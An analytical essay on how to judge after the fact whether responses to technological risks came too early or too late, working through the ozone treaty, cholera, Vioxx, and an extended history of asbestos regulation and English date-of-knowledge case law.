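# Judging after the fact whether a response to a technology's risks came too early or too late

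## What a verdict of "too early" or "too late" claims

A verdict on timing is a judgement, made after the event, that a government or another responsible body acted too early, too late or in good time against a technology's risks. Historians, public inquiries, courts and campaigners all make such judgements, and lawmakers cite them when the next technology comes along. Few who make these judgements state their standard, so two well-informed people can disagree about the same record even when both have the facts right.

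The treaty that protects the ozone layer has been judged both preventive and late. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate as the former chief American negotiator, praised the treaty as prevention because governments accepted real costs to head off a danger they knew mainly from unsettled computer models. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated what would have happened if the world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975, just after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning, and concluded that even the warning came too late to prevent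 the ozone hole over Antarctica. Both verdicts can appear in one report. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from an environmental policy institute, includes a table of "fast precautionary actions" under the treaty and a chart of the benefits of replacing CFCs earlier.

These verdicts are compatible. Benedick judged conduct by the evidence available in the 1980s, while Willi and colleagues assessed a consequence using what was known in 2021. "Too late to prevent the hole" is a claim about atmospheric chemistry, and it can be true even if nobody was at fault. Willi and colleagues themselves decline to call the historical path unreasonable, because in 1974 scientists still disputed the theory, nobody had a credible estimate of the costs, and forecasters did not expect noticeable ozone loss until the middle of the next century.

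### Three standards

Under the outcome standard, a grader looks at how things turned out and uses everything known today. Under the decision standard, the grader asks what the decision-maker knew or could have found out at the time, so that an official can't earn a good grade by never asking. Under the process standard, the grader asks whether the decision-maker looked for evidence, set review dates and changed course when the evidence changed.

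The ozone treaty is strongest on process. Its drafters set up independent expert panels to periodically reassess the science and the available substitutes, and Benedick reports that governments later extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. Someone could rate this process highly and still think that the first cuts came late.

The outcome standard suits someone who wants to know how much harm a delay caused, and the decision standard suits someone who wants to blame or excuse a minister. Graders go wrong when they establish the harm and then treat the blame as proved.

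In the table below, the rows show the decision standard and the columns show the outcome standard. The cholera and asbestos entries draw on *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen case histories from the European Environment Agency. The entry for a bad decision with a good outcome follows Joe Farman, one of the British scientists who reported the ozone hole in 1985. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, he credited the approaching end of the CFC problem to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

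| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | London authorities disable a suspect water pump in 1854 on a physician's evidence, and the cholera recedes. | Manufacturers replace toxic, flammable refrigerants with CFCs, which pass every customary safety test, and the ozone layer thins. |
| **Bad decision** | On Farman's reading, society hurries past the warnings about CFCs and escapes serious harm by luck. | Governments respond feebly to early reports on asbestos dust, and a century later asbestos kills about 3,000 people a year in Britain. |

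Benedick would surely disagree with the row of the lower left entry, but its column is not in dispute. People often confuse the two. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that how a decision turned out affected how people rated the thinking behind it. This effect is related to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was.

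### Three dates and a subtraction

A grader who adopts the decision standard needs three dates. The warning date is the date of the first credible scientific report that a technology may cause harm. The sufficiency date is the date when the available evidence first passed the bar for action, that is, the probability of harm above which acting was better than not acting, given the costs of both errors. The response date is the date when a measure able to reduce the harm took effect, which may fall years after a minister announced it. Then:

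lateness = response date − sufficiency date − fair time to implement

The fair time is however long a competent authority would have needed to draft the measure, enact it and carry it out.

In the cholera case, the warning date is 1849, when the London physician John Snow argued in a pamphlet that contaminated water spread the disease. At the end of August 1854, cholera broke out around Golden Square and killed about 500 people in ten days. Snow found that virtually all of the 83 people who had died there by 5 September had drawn their water from the pump in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. If the evidence became sufficient on 7 September, and a day is a fair time to remove a pump handle, lateness is zero.

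The verdict changes with the sufficiency date. Most experts at the time thought that cholera travelled through the air. The Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's thesis "untenable", and the biological mechanism remained unknown until Robert Koch announced his discovery of the cholera bacterium in 1884. A grader who insists on a known mechanism must put sufficiency at 1884, which gives minus thirty years, or thirty years too early. A grader who thinks the pamphlet alone justified closing suspect pumps will find that the authorities acted five years late. All three graders accept the same chronology and differ only on how much evidence was enough. Waiting for Koch is hard to defend when closing a pump only meant that some irritated residents had to walk further for water.

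A negative result means that the authority committed itself "too early", before the evidence justified the step. The risk may still have been real, as it was with cholera and the pump. However, an authority that waits for sufficient evidence and then works unusually fast will also score slightly below zero, and its response is better described as prompt. The charge of "too early" should therefore rest on a commitment made before the sufficiency date. If the evidence never becomes sufficient, there is no sufficiency date to subtract, and the complaint becomes that the measure was unjustified at any date.

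Much writing on the subject leaves out the sufficiency date. The European Environment Agency asked its chapter authors when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons followed. The answers give a warning date and a response date. Judging the response only by the gap between them assumes that the first credible warning was already enough to act on, and that assumption must be defended separately.

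### The Collingridge dilemma

The sufficiency date and the fair time to implement both tend to become less convenient as a technology spreads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy but too little is known to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

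His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

If the dilemma always held, no response could be judged too early or too late. Early decision-makers could plead ignorance, late ones could plead that they no longer had control, and there would be no moment at which anyone could have done better. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) rejects this dichotomy, arguing that knowledge comes by degrees and that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908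 could forecast those of the first mass-market cars.

The record of the past few decades supports Croy. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that surveys some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, the tension is real but much less disabling than its starkest form suggests. A new technology often does harm by an old route, such as a known pollutant or waste, and regulators can act on what they know about that route before they understand the technology itself. Control usually lags and then catches up, as when countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article adds that this works only where nature can tolerate the delay. Later control does not excuse a late response where damage is sudden or irreversible.

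A technology's novelty is a weak excuse for a late response if the way it did harm was familiar. The sufficiency date may fall early even for a very new product.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. This is close to the process standard, because it gives people credit for keeping options open, whatever happens later. Croy objects that easy correction costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for because, as Collingridge himself argues, nobody can yet predict how severe the mistakes will be. This is a good objection. A grader cannot fault a developer for not paying for unlimited flexibility, and has to ask what dangers the developer had some reason to expect.

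### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

One popular answer to early ignorance is the precautionary principle, which in its broadest sense is the idea that society should guard against possible harm before it has proof. German officials and scientists developed it in the 1970s while trying to explain why forests were dying, and governments have since written it into many treaties. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

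Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio version but attacks the Wingspread one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and not regulating both create risks, and a rule against creating risks forbids both. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

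Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, illustrates this with arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case the old limit was killing more than a hundred people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. Regulatory spending also harms health, because poorer people die sooner, and Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent. At $7 million per death, the arsenic rule would cause nearly 30 deaths a year, and at $15 million, the figure from one of the most careful studies, about 13. Sunstein endorses none of these numbers, but his argument requires only that they be possible, because under the strong principle a possible harm is enough to forbid the rule.

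Defenders can reply that officials habitually neglect distant and environmental risks, and that a principle favoring those risks corrects for this. Sunstein grants that this is sometimes true, but answers that health and environmental values are often on both sides, as with nuclear power. Defenders can also retreat to the Rio version, which avoids the objection because it already asks whether a measure is worth its cost. But that version, Principle 15, only rules out the lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay. It doesn't specify how much less than certainty is enough, so it doesn't fix a date by which a response was due. The strong principle does, because it always makes the sufficiency date the same as the warning date. But almost every response in history then counts as late, and by Sunstein's argument the principle also counts against those same responses because of the risks they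 created.

### Four tests for a criterion

Medicine has had a respected checklist since 1965, when the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out considerations for deciding whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. In 2001 the European Environment Agency found nothing comparable in public policy. There were several good proposals but "no generally accepted criteria" to help politicians make sound decisions under scientific uncertainty. Twenty years later, *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by staff at a gambling software company, still listed only contested examples of regulating too early or too late: early rules that allegedly held back the car industry, and a lack of rules that let people drink radioactive tonics. It adds that even with the outcomes known, people would assess them by different values.

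A grader can do better than this without waiting for everyone to agree on values. A defensible criterion should pass four tests:

1. It uses only what the decision-maker knew or could have found out at the time.
2. It can return either verdict, "too early" as well as "too late".
3. Two graders who apply it separately to the same record reach similar results.
4. Someone wrote it down before examining the case.

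The European Environment Agency's collection shows why all four tests matter. Its editors asked for conclusions in "the spirit of the times" and without "the luxury of hindsight", which is almost exactly the first test. The collection is weaker on the other three. All fourteen of its cases are regulatory false negatives, real risks that authorities left uncontrolled despite credible warnings. The editors also looked for cases of needless regulation. They invited industry representatives to submit some and considered an American book that offered about 25, but the people who had recommended the book would not put forward even its strongest half-dozen. That may mean such cases are rare, or equally that nobody had agreed beforehand what one would look like.

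The editors also disclose that most of the chapter authors had taken part in the histories they were judging. Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases, helped discover the ozone hole, and the author of the asbestos chapter helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. They were clearly experts, but a reader cannot tell whether an outsider with the same documents would have given the same grades.

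A criterion can pass these tests and still be wrong. "Act only when the mechanism is known" relies on contemporary evidence, can return either verdict, is easy for two graders to apply alike and is short enough to write down in advance. But it would have left the handle on the Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak, because the mechanism of the disease was not yet established. The tests screen out criteria that people bend to fit the result, but deciding how much evidence to require before acting still takes an argument about the harm each kind of error would do.

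Four cases test these ideas in different ways. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral widely used in building and manufacturing, a century before the government decided to ban its "white" form. Refiners added a lead compound to petrol from the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and for decades its makers and critics fought over who had to prove what. A global treaty on CFCs came thirteen years after a theoretical warning about them, which was quick compared with the response to asbestos but slow given the damage to the ozone layer. In 1974, biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before any accident had happened, and the epidemics that some of them feared never came.

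## Dating when enough was known: the case of asbestos

To find a sufficiency date, a grader has to reconstruct the evidence year by year, listing each study under the year a decision-maker could first have read it. Graders who know how things turned out tend to read too much into vague remarks in old reports. They also forget to say what the evidence had to show to count as enough. Environmental officials, medical statisticians and English judges have each worked out a method for finding the date. No single method settles the asbestos case, but together they leave much less to dispute.

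### Levels of proof

The four questions behind the *Late lessons* collection do not settle when enough was known. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* offers a scale for dating this, with four levels of proof and examples of how each is used.

| Level of proof | Who has used it |
|---|---|
| Scientific suspicion of risk | Sweden's chemicals law of 1973, for regulators who want to take precautions |
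| Reasonable grounds for concern | The European Commission, in its paper on the precautionary principle |
| Balance of evidence | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1995 and 2001 |
| Beyond all reasonable doubt | Criminal courts; also the Swedish law, for manufacturers who say that a substance is safe |

The Swedish law used standards of proof from both ends of the scale. A regulator could act against a chemical on suspicion, but its maker had to prove it safe almost beyond reasonable doubt.

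The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* calls the choice of level of proof a political decision, because it changes who bears the consequences of a mistake. A grader can postpone that choice when dating the evidence by giving a date for each level. Writing "reasonable grounds in 1911, balance of evidence in 1930" tells readers much more than writing "1930", and lets them use the date for whichever level they prefer.

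The weakness is that the levels are defined only in words, so graders will disagree about whether an experiment on rats gives reasonable grounds for concern about people.

### Pooling the trials again after each new one

Statisticians can replace the words with numbers if there are enough comparable studies. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. In a cumulative meta-analysis, the statistician adds the studies in order of date and recalculates the estimate after each one. A careful reader could have calculated each of these estimates at the time.

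In drug trials the usual quantity is the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among patients who take the drug divided by the rate among those who don't. After k trials:

pooled ln RR = (w₁ ln RR₁ + w₂ ln RR₂ + … + wₖ ln RRₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each weight w is one divided by the variance of that trial's result, so larger trials count for more. The common "random-effects" version adds the variance between trials to each trial's variance before dividing. The standard error of the pooled figure is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, and it usually shrinks as trials accumulate. By convention, the evidence counts as "significant" when the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely above 1.

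Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, did this for a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. American regulators approved it in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then some 80 million people had taken it. The researchers entered each trial in the year when its safety data first reached the regulator, a major conference or a journal. By the end of 2000 the trials covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the pooled relative risk was 2.30 (interval 1.22 to 4.33). A year later there were 64 heart attacks among 21,432 patients, and the estimate was 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02). The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

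There is one serious objection to Jüni and colleagues' date of 2000. A large trial that year found about five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller, but many doctors thought this was because naproxen protected the heart. Jüni and colleagues answered by pooling eleven observational studies, in which naproxen cut the risk by only about 14%, but some of those studies were not published until 2002. In the trials themselves, rofecoxib's relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen and 1.04 against placebo. That difference could easily have been chance, but a sceptic in 2000 could have cited it as evidence that naproxen was protective.

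A later analysis avoids the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. According to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000*, 21 of 30 such trials were complete by December 2000, and they gave a rate ratio of 2.18 for death or a cardiovascular event caused by a clot. Merck, at least, could have calculated this then. Six months later the estimated excess risk had fallen from 118% to 35%, and it ended at 43%, so the December 2000 estimate correctly showed an increased risk but overstated its size.

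The date depends on the data used. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, a retrospective study of European health records, reports a strong association with heart attacks from the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, which used British records, reports a significant association only in the drug's third year on the market. The estimated relative risk was nearly the same in the second year (1.48) as in the third (1.46), but by the third year there were more patients and the confidence interval no longer included 1.

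A date based on statistical significance depends partly on how fast someone collected data. Testing after every new study also produces more false alarms than testing once. A grader should therefore report the whole series of estimates with their confidence intervals, not only the date when the interval first excluded 1.

Nobody can do this for asbestos, because there were no trials and the few early studies differed too much in design to pool. But the rule about entering evidence when it became available still applies, as does the practice of recording the uncertainty as it stood at the time.

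### The date of knowledge in court

When a worker sues over an old injury, English judges have to decide when the employer knew, or should have known, that the work was dangerous. The employer is liable in negligence only from that time, which lawyers call the date of knowledge.

The classic statement of the test comes from a 1968 case about a factory worker who died of scrotal cancer after mineral oil had soaked his clothes for years. XpertHR's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* summarises the test. An employer may follow recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but must make a reasonable effort to learn of new findings about a danger and act on them without undue delay. An employer who knows more than the average may have to take more than average precautions. Employers must also weigh the likelihood and gravity of injury against what precautions would achieve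 and cost.

In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), a claim by deafened shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill said that courts should be "slow to blame" an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". He put the date of knowledge at 1963. Some of the men had worked in the yards since the 1930s, but they could recover damages only for the hearing they lost after 1963, according to the legal website legalguide.ie. An Institute of Acoustics paper traces professional writing on noise and deafness back to 1886, 77 years before Mustill's date. That date did not apply to every employer. The solicitor Tony Walton describes a later case in which a judge decided that a haulage firm would not have known of the danger to its lorry drivers until 1972.

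The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) applied the test to knitting factories, where workers had lost hearing at noise levels between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code recommended a limit of 90 decibels, and the judges had to decide when an average employer could no longer rely on that limit.

| Judges | When an average employer should have known | Time allowed to act | Liable from |
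|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, and three of five Supreme Court justices | 1988, when a draft European directive became widely known | 2 years | January 1990 |
| Court of Appeal | 1987, when officials published the draft a second time | 6 to 9 months | January 1988 |
| The two dissenting justices | 1976, from the code itself and other material | not separately fixed | late 1970s |

The judges were in effect using the formula for lateness. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, describes the same shift for better-informed employers. Two companies had understood the risk by early 1983, so the trial judge held them potentially liable from 1985, but the Court of Appeal moved the date to late 1983.

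The test is a good version of the decision standard because judges wrote it down before the cases they now apply it to, and they use only sources from the period in question. It does less well on agreement between graders. According to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, all the Supreme Court justices accepted the 1968 statement of the test but differed by more than ten years when they applied it.

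The test of what an employer should have known also cannot be applied to governments unchanged. An average employer may be able to rely on official guidance, though not always. In *Bussey v 00654701 Ltd* (2018), an asbestos case, the Court of Appeal refused to treat an official technical note as a universal test of what an employer could foresee. A government cannot rely on official guidance in this way, because it wrote the guidance. It is better to treat a ministry with its own factory inspectors and doctors as an employer with greater than average knowledge, and so to set an earlier date for when it knew enough.

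### Asbestosis, 1898 to 1930

Doctors recognised asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs by asbestos dust, long before they recognised the cancers asbestos causes. Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories in Britain, gave the warning in 1898. *Asbestos*, by Gee, a former trade-union safety adviser, and Greenberg, a former medical inspector of factories, quotes her at length. Deane listed asbestos among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger" to health, and mentioned workers whose lung injuries doctors had attributed to the job. A medical inspector examined the dust under a microscope and saw sharp, glass-like particles. The evidence consisted of field observations and a plausible mechanism, without any counts.

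In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people from his first workroom, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked the nine deaths. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, again to little effect.

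Experiments with rats followed in 1911. The British Factory Department later conceded that by then there had been "reasonable grounds for suspicion" about heavy dust, and it pressed for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes. But its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to go further. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Judged by the balance of evidence, the insurers acted about twelve years too early, but they stood to lose only some premiums if they were wrong, so it made sense for them to act on less evidence.

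Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, produced the first proper study in 1930. Of the 363 asbestos workers they examined, 25% had asbestosis. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the job to 66% among those with twenty years or more, a gradient that is hard to explain by anything except the dust. The true rate was probably higher, because the two men examined only current employees, and the sickest had left. Deane had warned of this problem in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has its "old workers" who seem to thrive on it.

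Deane and the editors at the European Environment Agency disagree about whether officials could have had such figures sooner. Deane called reliable mortality statistics for any one factory "practically unattainable" with the time and opportunity her department had. The editors say that methods for monitoring a workforce were "well within the capabilities of the day". Both may be right, since Deane was describing her own resources and the editors were describing the state of medicine. But the government decided what resources she had. Merewether and Price began their inquiry after two medical reports in 1928 and published it in 1930. An inquiry started in 1906, with Murray's patient and his nine dead colleagues, would probably have produced a usable answer by 1910, though a less precise one, since fewer people had by then worked with asbestos for twenty years.

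### The two cancers

The link between asbestos and lung cancer took longer to establish. Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States published cases in asbestos workers from 1935, but a handful of cases could not show whether the cancer was more common in these workers than chance would predict. German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused the cancer and began compensating for it in 1943. In Britain, the chief inspector of factories reported in 1949 that lung cancer was unusually common in autopsies of people with asbestosis.

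In 1953 the British asbestos firm Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. Three in-house studies had found no sign of lung cancer there, but the company doctor who worked on them admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". Doll compared the workers with the general population and found that those with twenty years or more of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. He published the result in 1955, although the company's directors tried to suppress it. Smoking later made the risk from asbestos harder to assess. According to a 1979 study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50.

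Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is normally so rare that any cluster is striking. In the 1950s a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed a number of cases around the asbestos mines and sent some to a pathologist, Wagner. They toured the area and asked families and workmates about each patient's past. By Gee and Greenberg's count, they found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two of 47 cases. Some patients' only exposure was playing on the waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published in 1960 without a comparison group, but the disease was so rare that they hardly needed one.

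In 1964, Irving Selikoff in New York reported how common asbestos disease was among insulation workers. A company had refused him its records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 workers with twenty years or more of exposure, 339 had asbestosis. The workers' lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. In London, Molly Newhouse studied 76 mesothelioma cases from one hospital's records. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. By then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

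Applying the levels of proof to the record gives nine dates. The criminal standard is left out because the Swedish law used it for claims of safety, not for warnings.

| Level of proof | Asbestosis | Lung cancer | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific suspicion of risk | 1898: Deane's observations | 1935: first published cases | 1940s: isolated cases |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | 1911: rat experiments | 1938: German authorities accept the link | 1960: Wagner's cases |
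| Balance of evidence | 1930: Merewether and Price | 1955: Doll | 1964: Selikoff and Newhouse |

Some of these dates are debatable. Someone stricter might date concern about asbestosis from 1924 instead of 1911, because 1924 was the year of the first inquest on an asbestos worker, Nellie Kershaw, whose doctor said he saw ten or twelve such cases a year. But no reasonable reading gives the three diseases the same dates. The European Environment Agency's own table treats the mesothelioma risk as unknown before 1959, yet gives 1965 as the date from which all three diseases were "known" risks. Using that single date leaves out 35 years in which the government already had good evidence of asbestosis.

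### Why the harm stayed out of sight

Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma after about 40 years on average. The illnesses found in any study are therefore the result of working conditions that no longer exist. If a factory has cut its dust in the meantime, its owners can say the danger is over, and no one can prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. By then the dust is lower again, and the owners can repeat the claim. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

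Murray had reasoned this way in 1906. In 1964 a speaker at a New York conference applied the same reasoning to the Rochdale workers, and suggested that the specific hazards had possibly been "completely eliminated" in the parts of the factory that the 1931 rules covered. Mesothelioma in people who started work under those rules in 1931 would have appeared, on average, in about 1971, after the government had replaced them with the 1969 rules. Cases among people who started work under the 1969 rules that year would have appeared, on average, in about 2009, ten years after Britain banned asbestos.

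The same delay limits negative studies. The excess of lung cancer that Selikoff found became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up, so a ten-year study that found no excess would have been weak evidence of safety. A grader should record such a study together with its length of follow-up.

This excuses some uncertainty about low levels of dust, but not ignorance about high ones. The gap was smaller for asbestosis, which was common enough and appeared early enough for Merewether and Price to find it in people who were still working. Controls strict enough to prevent asbestosis would also have reduced the cancers, whether or not anyone knew about them.

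### Factory workers, insulators and families

Most early studies covered factories, where researchers could find workers and records. The people who cut, sprayed and stripped asbestos on ships and building sites were studied less, though they breathed more dust. Julian Peto, who studies asbestos cancers, later called the concentration on factories a "stupid mistake".

Direct evidence about insulation workers came only with Selikoff in 1964, but there was a good case for acting earlier because they breathed the same dust as textile workers. Merewether and Price had studied only textile workers for their 1930 report, but the report also dealt with workers in other industries, as Lord Justice Judge remarked in the Court of Appeal's *Maguire v Harland & Wolff Plc* (2005). For asbestosis in insulators, 1930 is therefore the better date for when enough was known, and 1964 suits only a grader who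 requires a separate study of every trade.

Maguire concerned Teresa Maguire, whose husband James worked as a boilermaker at a Liverpool shipyard until 1965 and came home with dust on his clothes. She married him in December 1961, fell ill with mesothelioma in 2000 and died in 2004. The yard admitted that it had wrongly exposed him, but the parties disputed whether it should have foreseen a danger to her between 1961 and 1965.

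The trial judge called the danger "reasonably foreseeable, indeed obvious". In 1988, on very similar facts, another judge had decided that nobody in industry thought about dust in the home before October 1965, except in cases near asbestos works. The Court of Appeal overturned the award by two to one. *Secondary exposure to asbestos*, a note by the law firm Thompsons, gives the reasons. The majority found that the literature did not mention second-hand exposure until Newhouse's paper appeared in late 1965. The dissenting judge relied on a 1960 Factory Inspectorate booklet that named overalls as a source of dust, and thought it obvious that a wife would wash them. The first point in *Maguire v Harland and Wolff Plc and Another*, a summary of the ruling, is that courts must be careful of hindsight.

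The majority's date of late 1965 may be right for the shipyard but about five years too late for the ministry. Wagner's 1960 paper in the *British Journal of Industrial Medicine* included people who had never worked with asbestos, and Van den Borre and Deboosere (2017) say in *Understanding a Man-Made Epidemic* that it demonstrated the risk from second-hand exposure as well. A shipyard manager might fairly have missed a study of South African miners and their neighbours, but the government's medical inspectors, whose job was to read that journal, had less excuse.

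Lord Justice Mance dissented in Maguire in favour of the earlier date but wrote the leading judgment for the later one in Baker, so the difference can't be put down simply to some judges being harder on employers. The courts went further back for the workmen themselves. In a case on BAILII, the Court of Appeal said that the occupiers of buildings where contractors handled asbestos ought to have known of the danger by 1958 at the latest.

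### Rules and bans

Parliament responded quickly at first. Within a year of Merewether and Price's report, Britain had the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Regulations in 1969 led to a limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre of factory air. Officials set it without considering either cancer, and Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level. In Gee and Greenberg's account, the 1969 rules also left out the users of asbestos products. A 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying at 47 after a few months in an asbestos plant, pushed the government to carry out the recommendations of an inquiry that had reported in 1979. In 1984 the government required contractors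 to hold licences and cut the limits to 0.5 million fibres for white asbestos and 0.2 million for brown. It adopted a ban on all forms in 1998, which took effect in 1999. The European Union adopted a ban at about the same time and gave member states until 2005 to apply it.

Two years is a fair allowance for implementation when calculating how late each step came. The judges in Baker allowed the same, and Britain needed one year in 1931. The sufficiency dates below are based on the balance of evidence. Scientists long argued over whether white asbestos was as dangerous as the blue and brown kinds, so the last row uses 1986, by which time the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all of them cause cancer.

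| Harm | Sufficiency date | Response date | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis in factories, if the 1931 rules count | 1930 | 1931 | None (prompt) |
| Asbestosis in factories, if they don't | 1930 | 1969 | 37 years |
| Lung cancer | 1955 | 1984 | 27 years |
| Mesothelioma in insulation workers | 1964 | 1984 | 18 years |
| Cancer from white asbestos, judged by the ban | 1986 | 1999 | 11 years |

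The first two rows differ by a whole working life because there were only two prosecutions, and a rule that inspectors rarely enforce may not count as a response at all. The truth probably lies between the two, since dust levels did fall in the regulated parts of the larger factories.

Sweden moved faster. *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* (Westerholm, Remaéus and Svartengren, 2017) starts from a Communist Party motion of January 1972 that asked parliament to ban asbestos. Parliament declined but ordered a review. The safety board banned blue asbestos in 1973, and employers and unions agreed to switch to other materials. Imports of raw asbestos fell from 16,700 tonnes in 1968 to about 1,000 in 1984. Rules close to a total ban took effect in July 1982, ten years after the first proposal, in a country that tried hard and had about 3,000 separate uses to deal with. Two years is therefore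 enough time to allow for a dust limit but clearly too short for a complete ban. Allowing ten years instead could shrink the eleven years in the last row to three.

Canada, a large exporter of white asbestos, challenged the French and European bans at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. Under that ruling, a government may rely on qualified scientists who are in the minority when it bans a product, and need not show that most of the evidence is on its side.

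American regulators fared worse in court. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule to phase out most asbestos products. A federal appeals court struck down most of it in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, because the agency hadn't shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. The case was about costs and alternatives, and hardly at all about whether asbestos causes cancer. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, giving some chlorine plants up to twelve years to convert. Industry groups sued. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later. The 2024 rule came sixty years after Selikoff's paper, and for most of that time regulators had the evidence for a ban but lacked the legal authority to impose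 one.

### What would a ban in 1965 have saved?

The best-known estimate of the effects of delay is for the Netherlands. Gee and Greenberg report that banning asbestos in 1965, when experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, rather than in 1993 would have spared the country some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The Dutch health and social security ministry estimated totals of 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders for 1969 to 2030. Gee and Greenberg take the savings from a 1999 report by H. Heerings, *Asbestos — deep in the very fibres of society*, which a consultancy wrote for Greenpeace Netherlands. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, which is a reason to check the report's assumptions but doesn't make its figures wrong.

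On the figures given, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 65% of all the victims. With an average delay of 40 years, most mesothelioma deaths up to about 2005 come from exposure before 1965, which the ban could not have prevented. The reduction would have to come mostly from the last 25 years of the period, plus the lung cancers and asbestosis that develop sooner. This is possible because asbestos use kept rising after 1965. Imports to the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, and Van den Borre and Deboosere put the Belgian peak at 1972, with deaths among men following the growth of the industry 40 years earlier. But the ban could have spared 65% of victims only if it had almost ended exposure in 1965.

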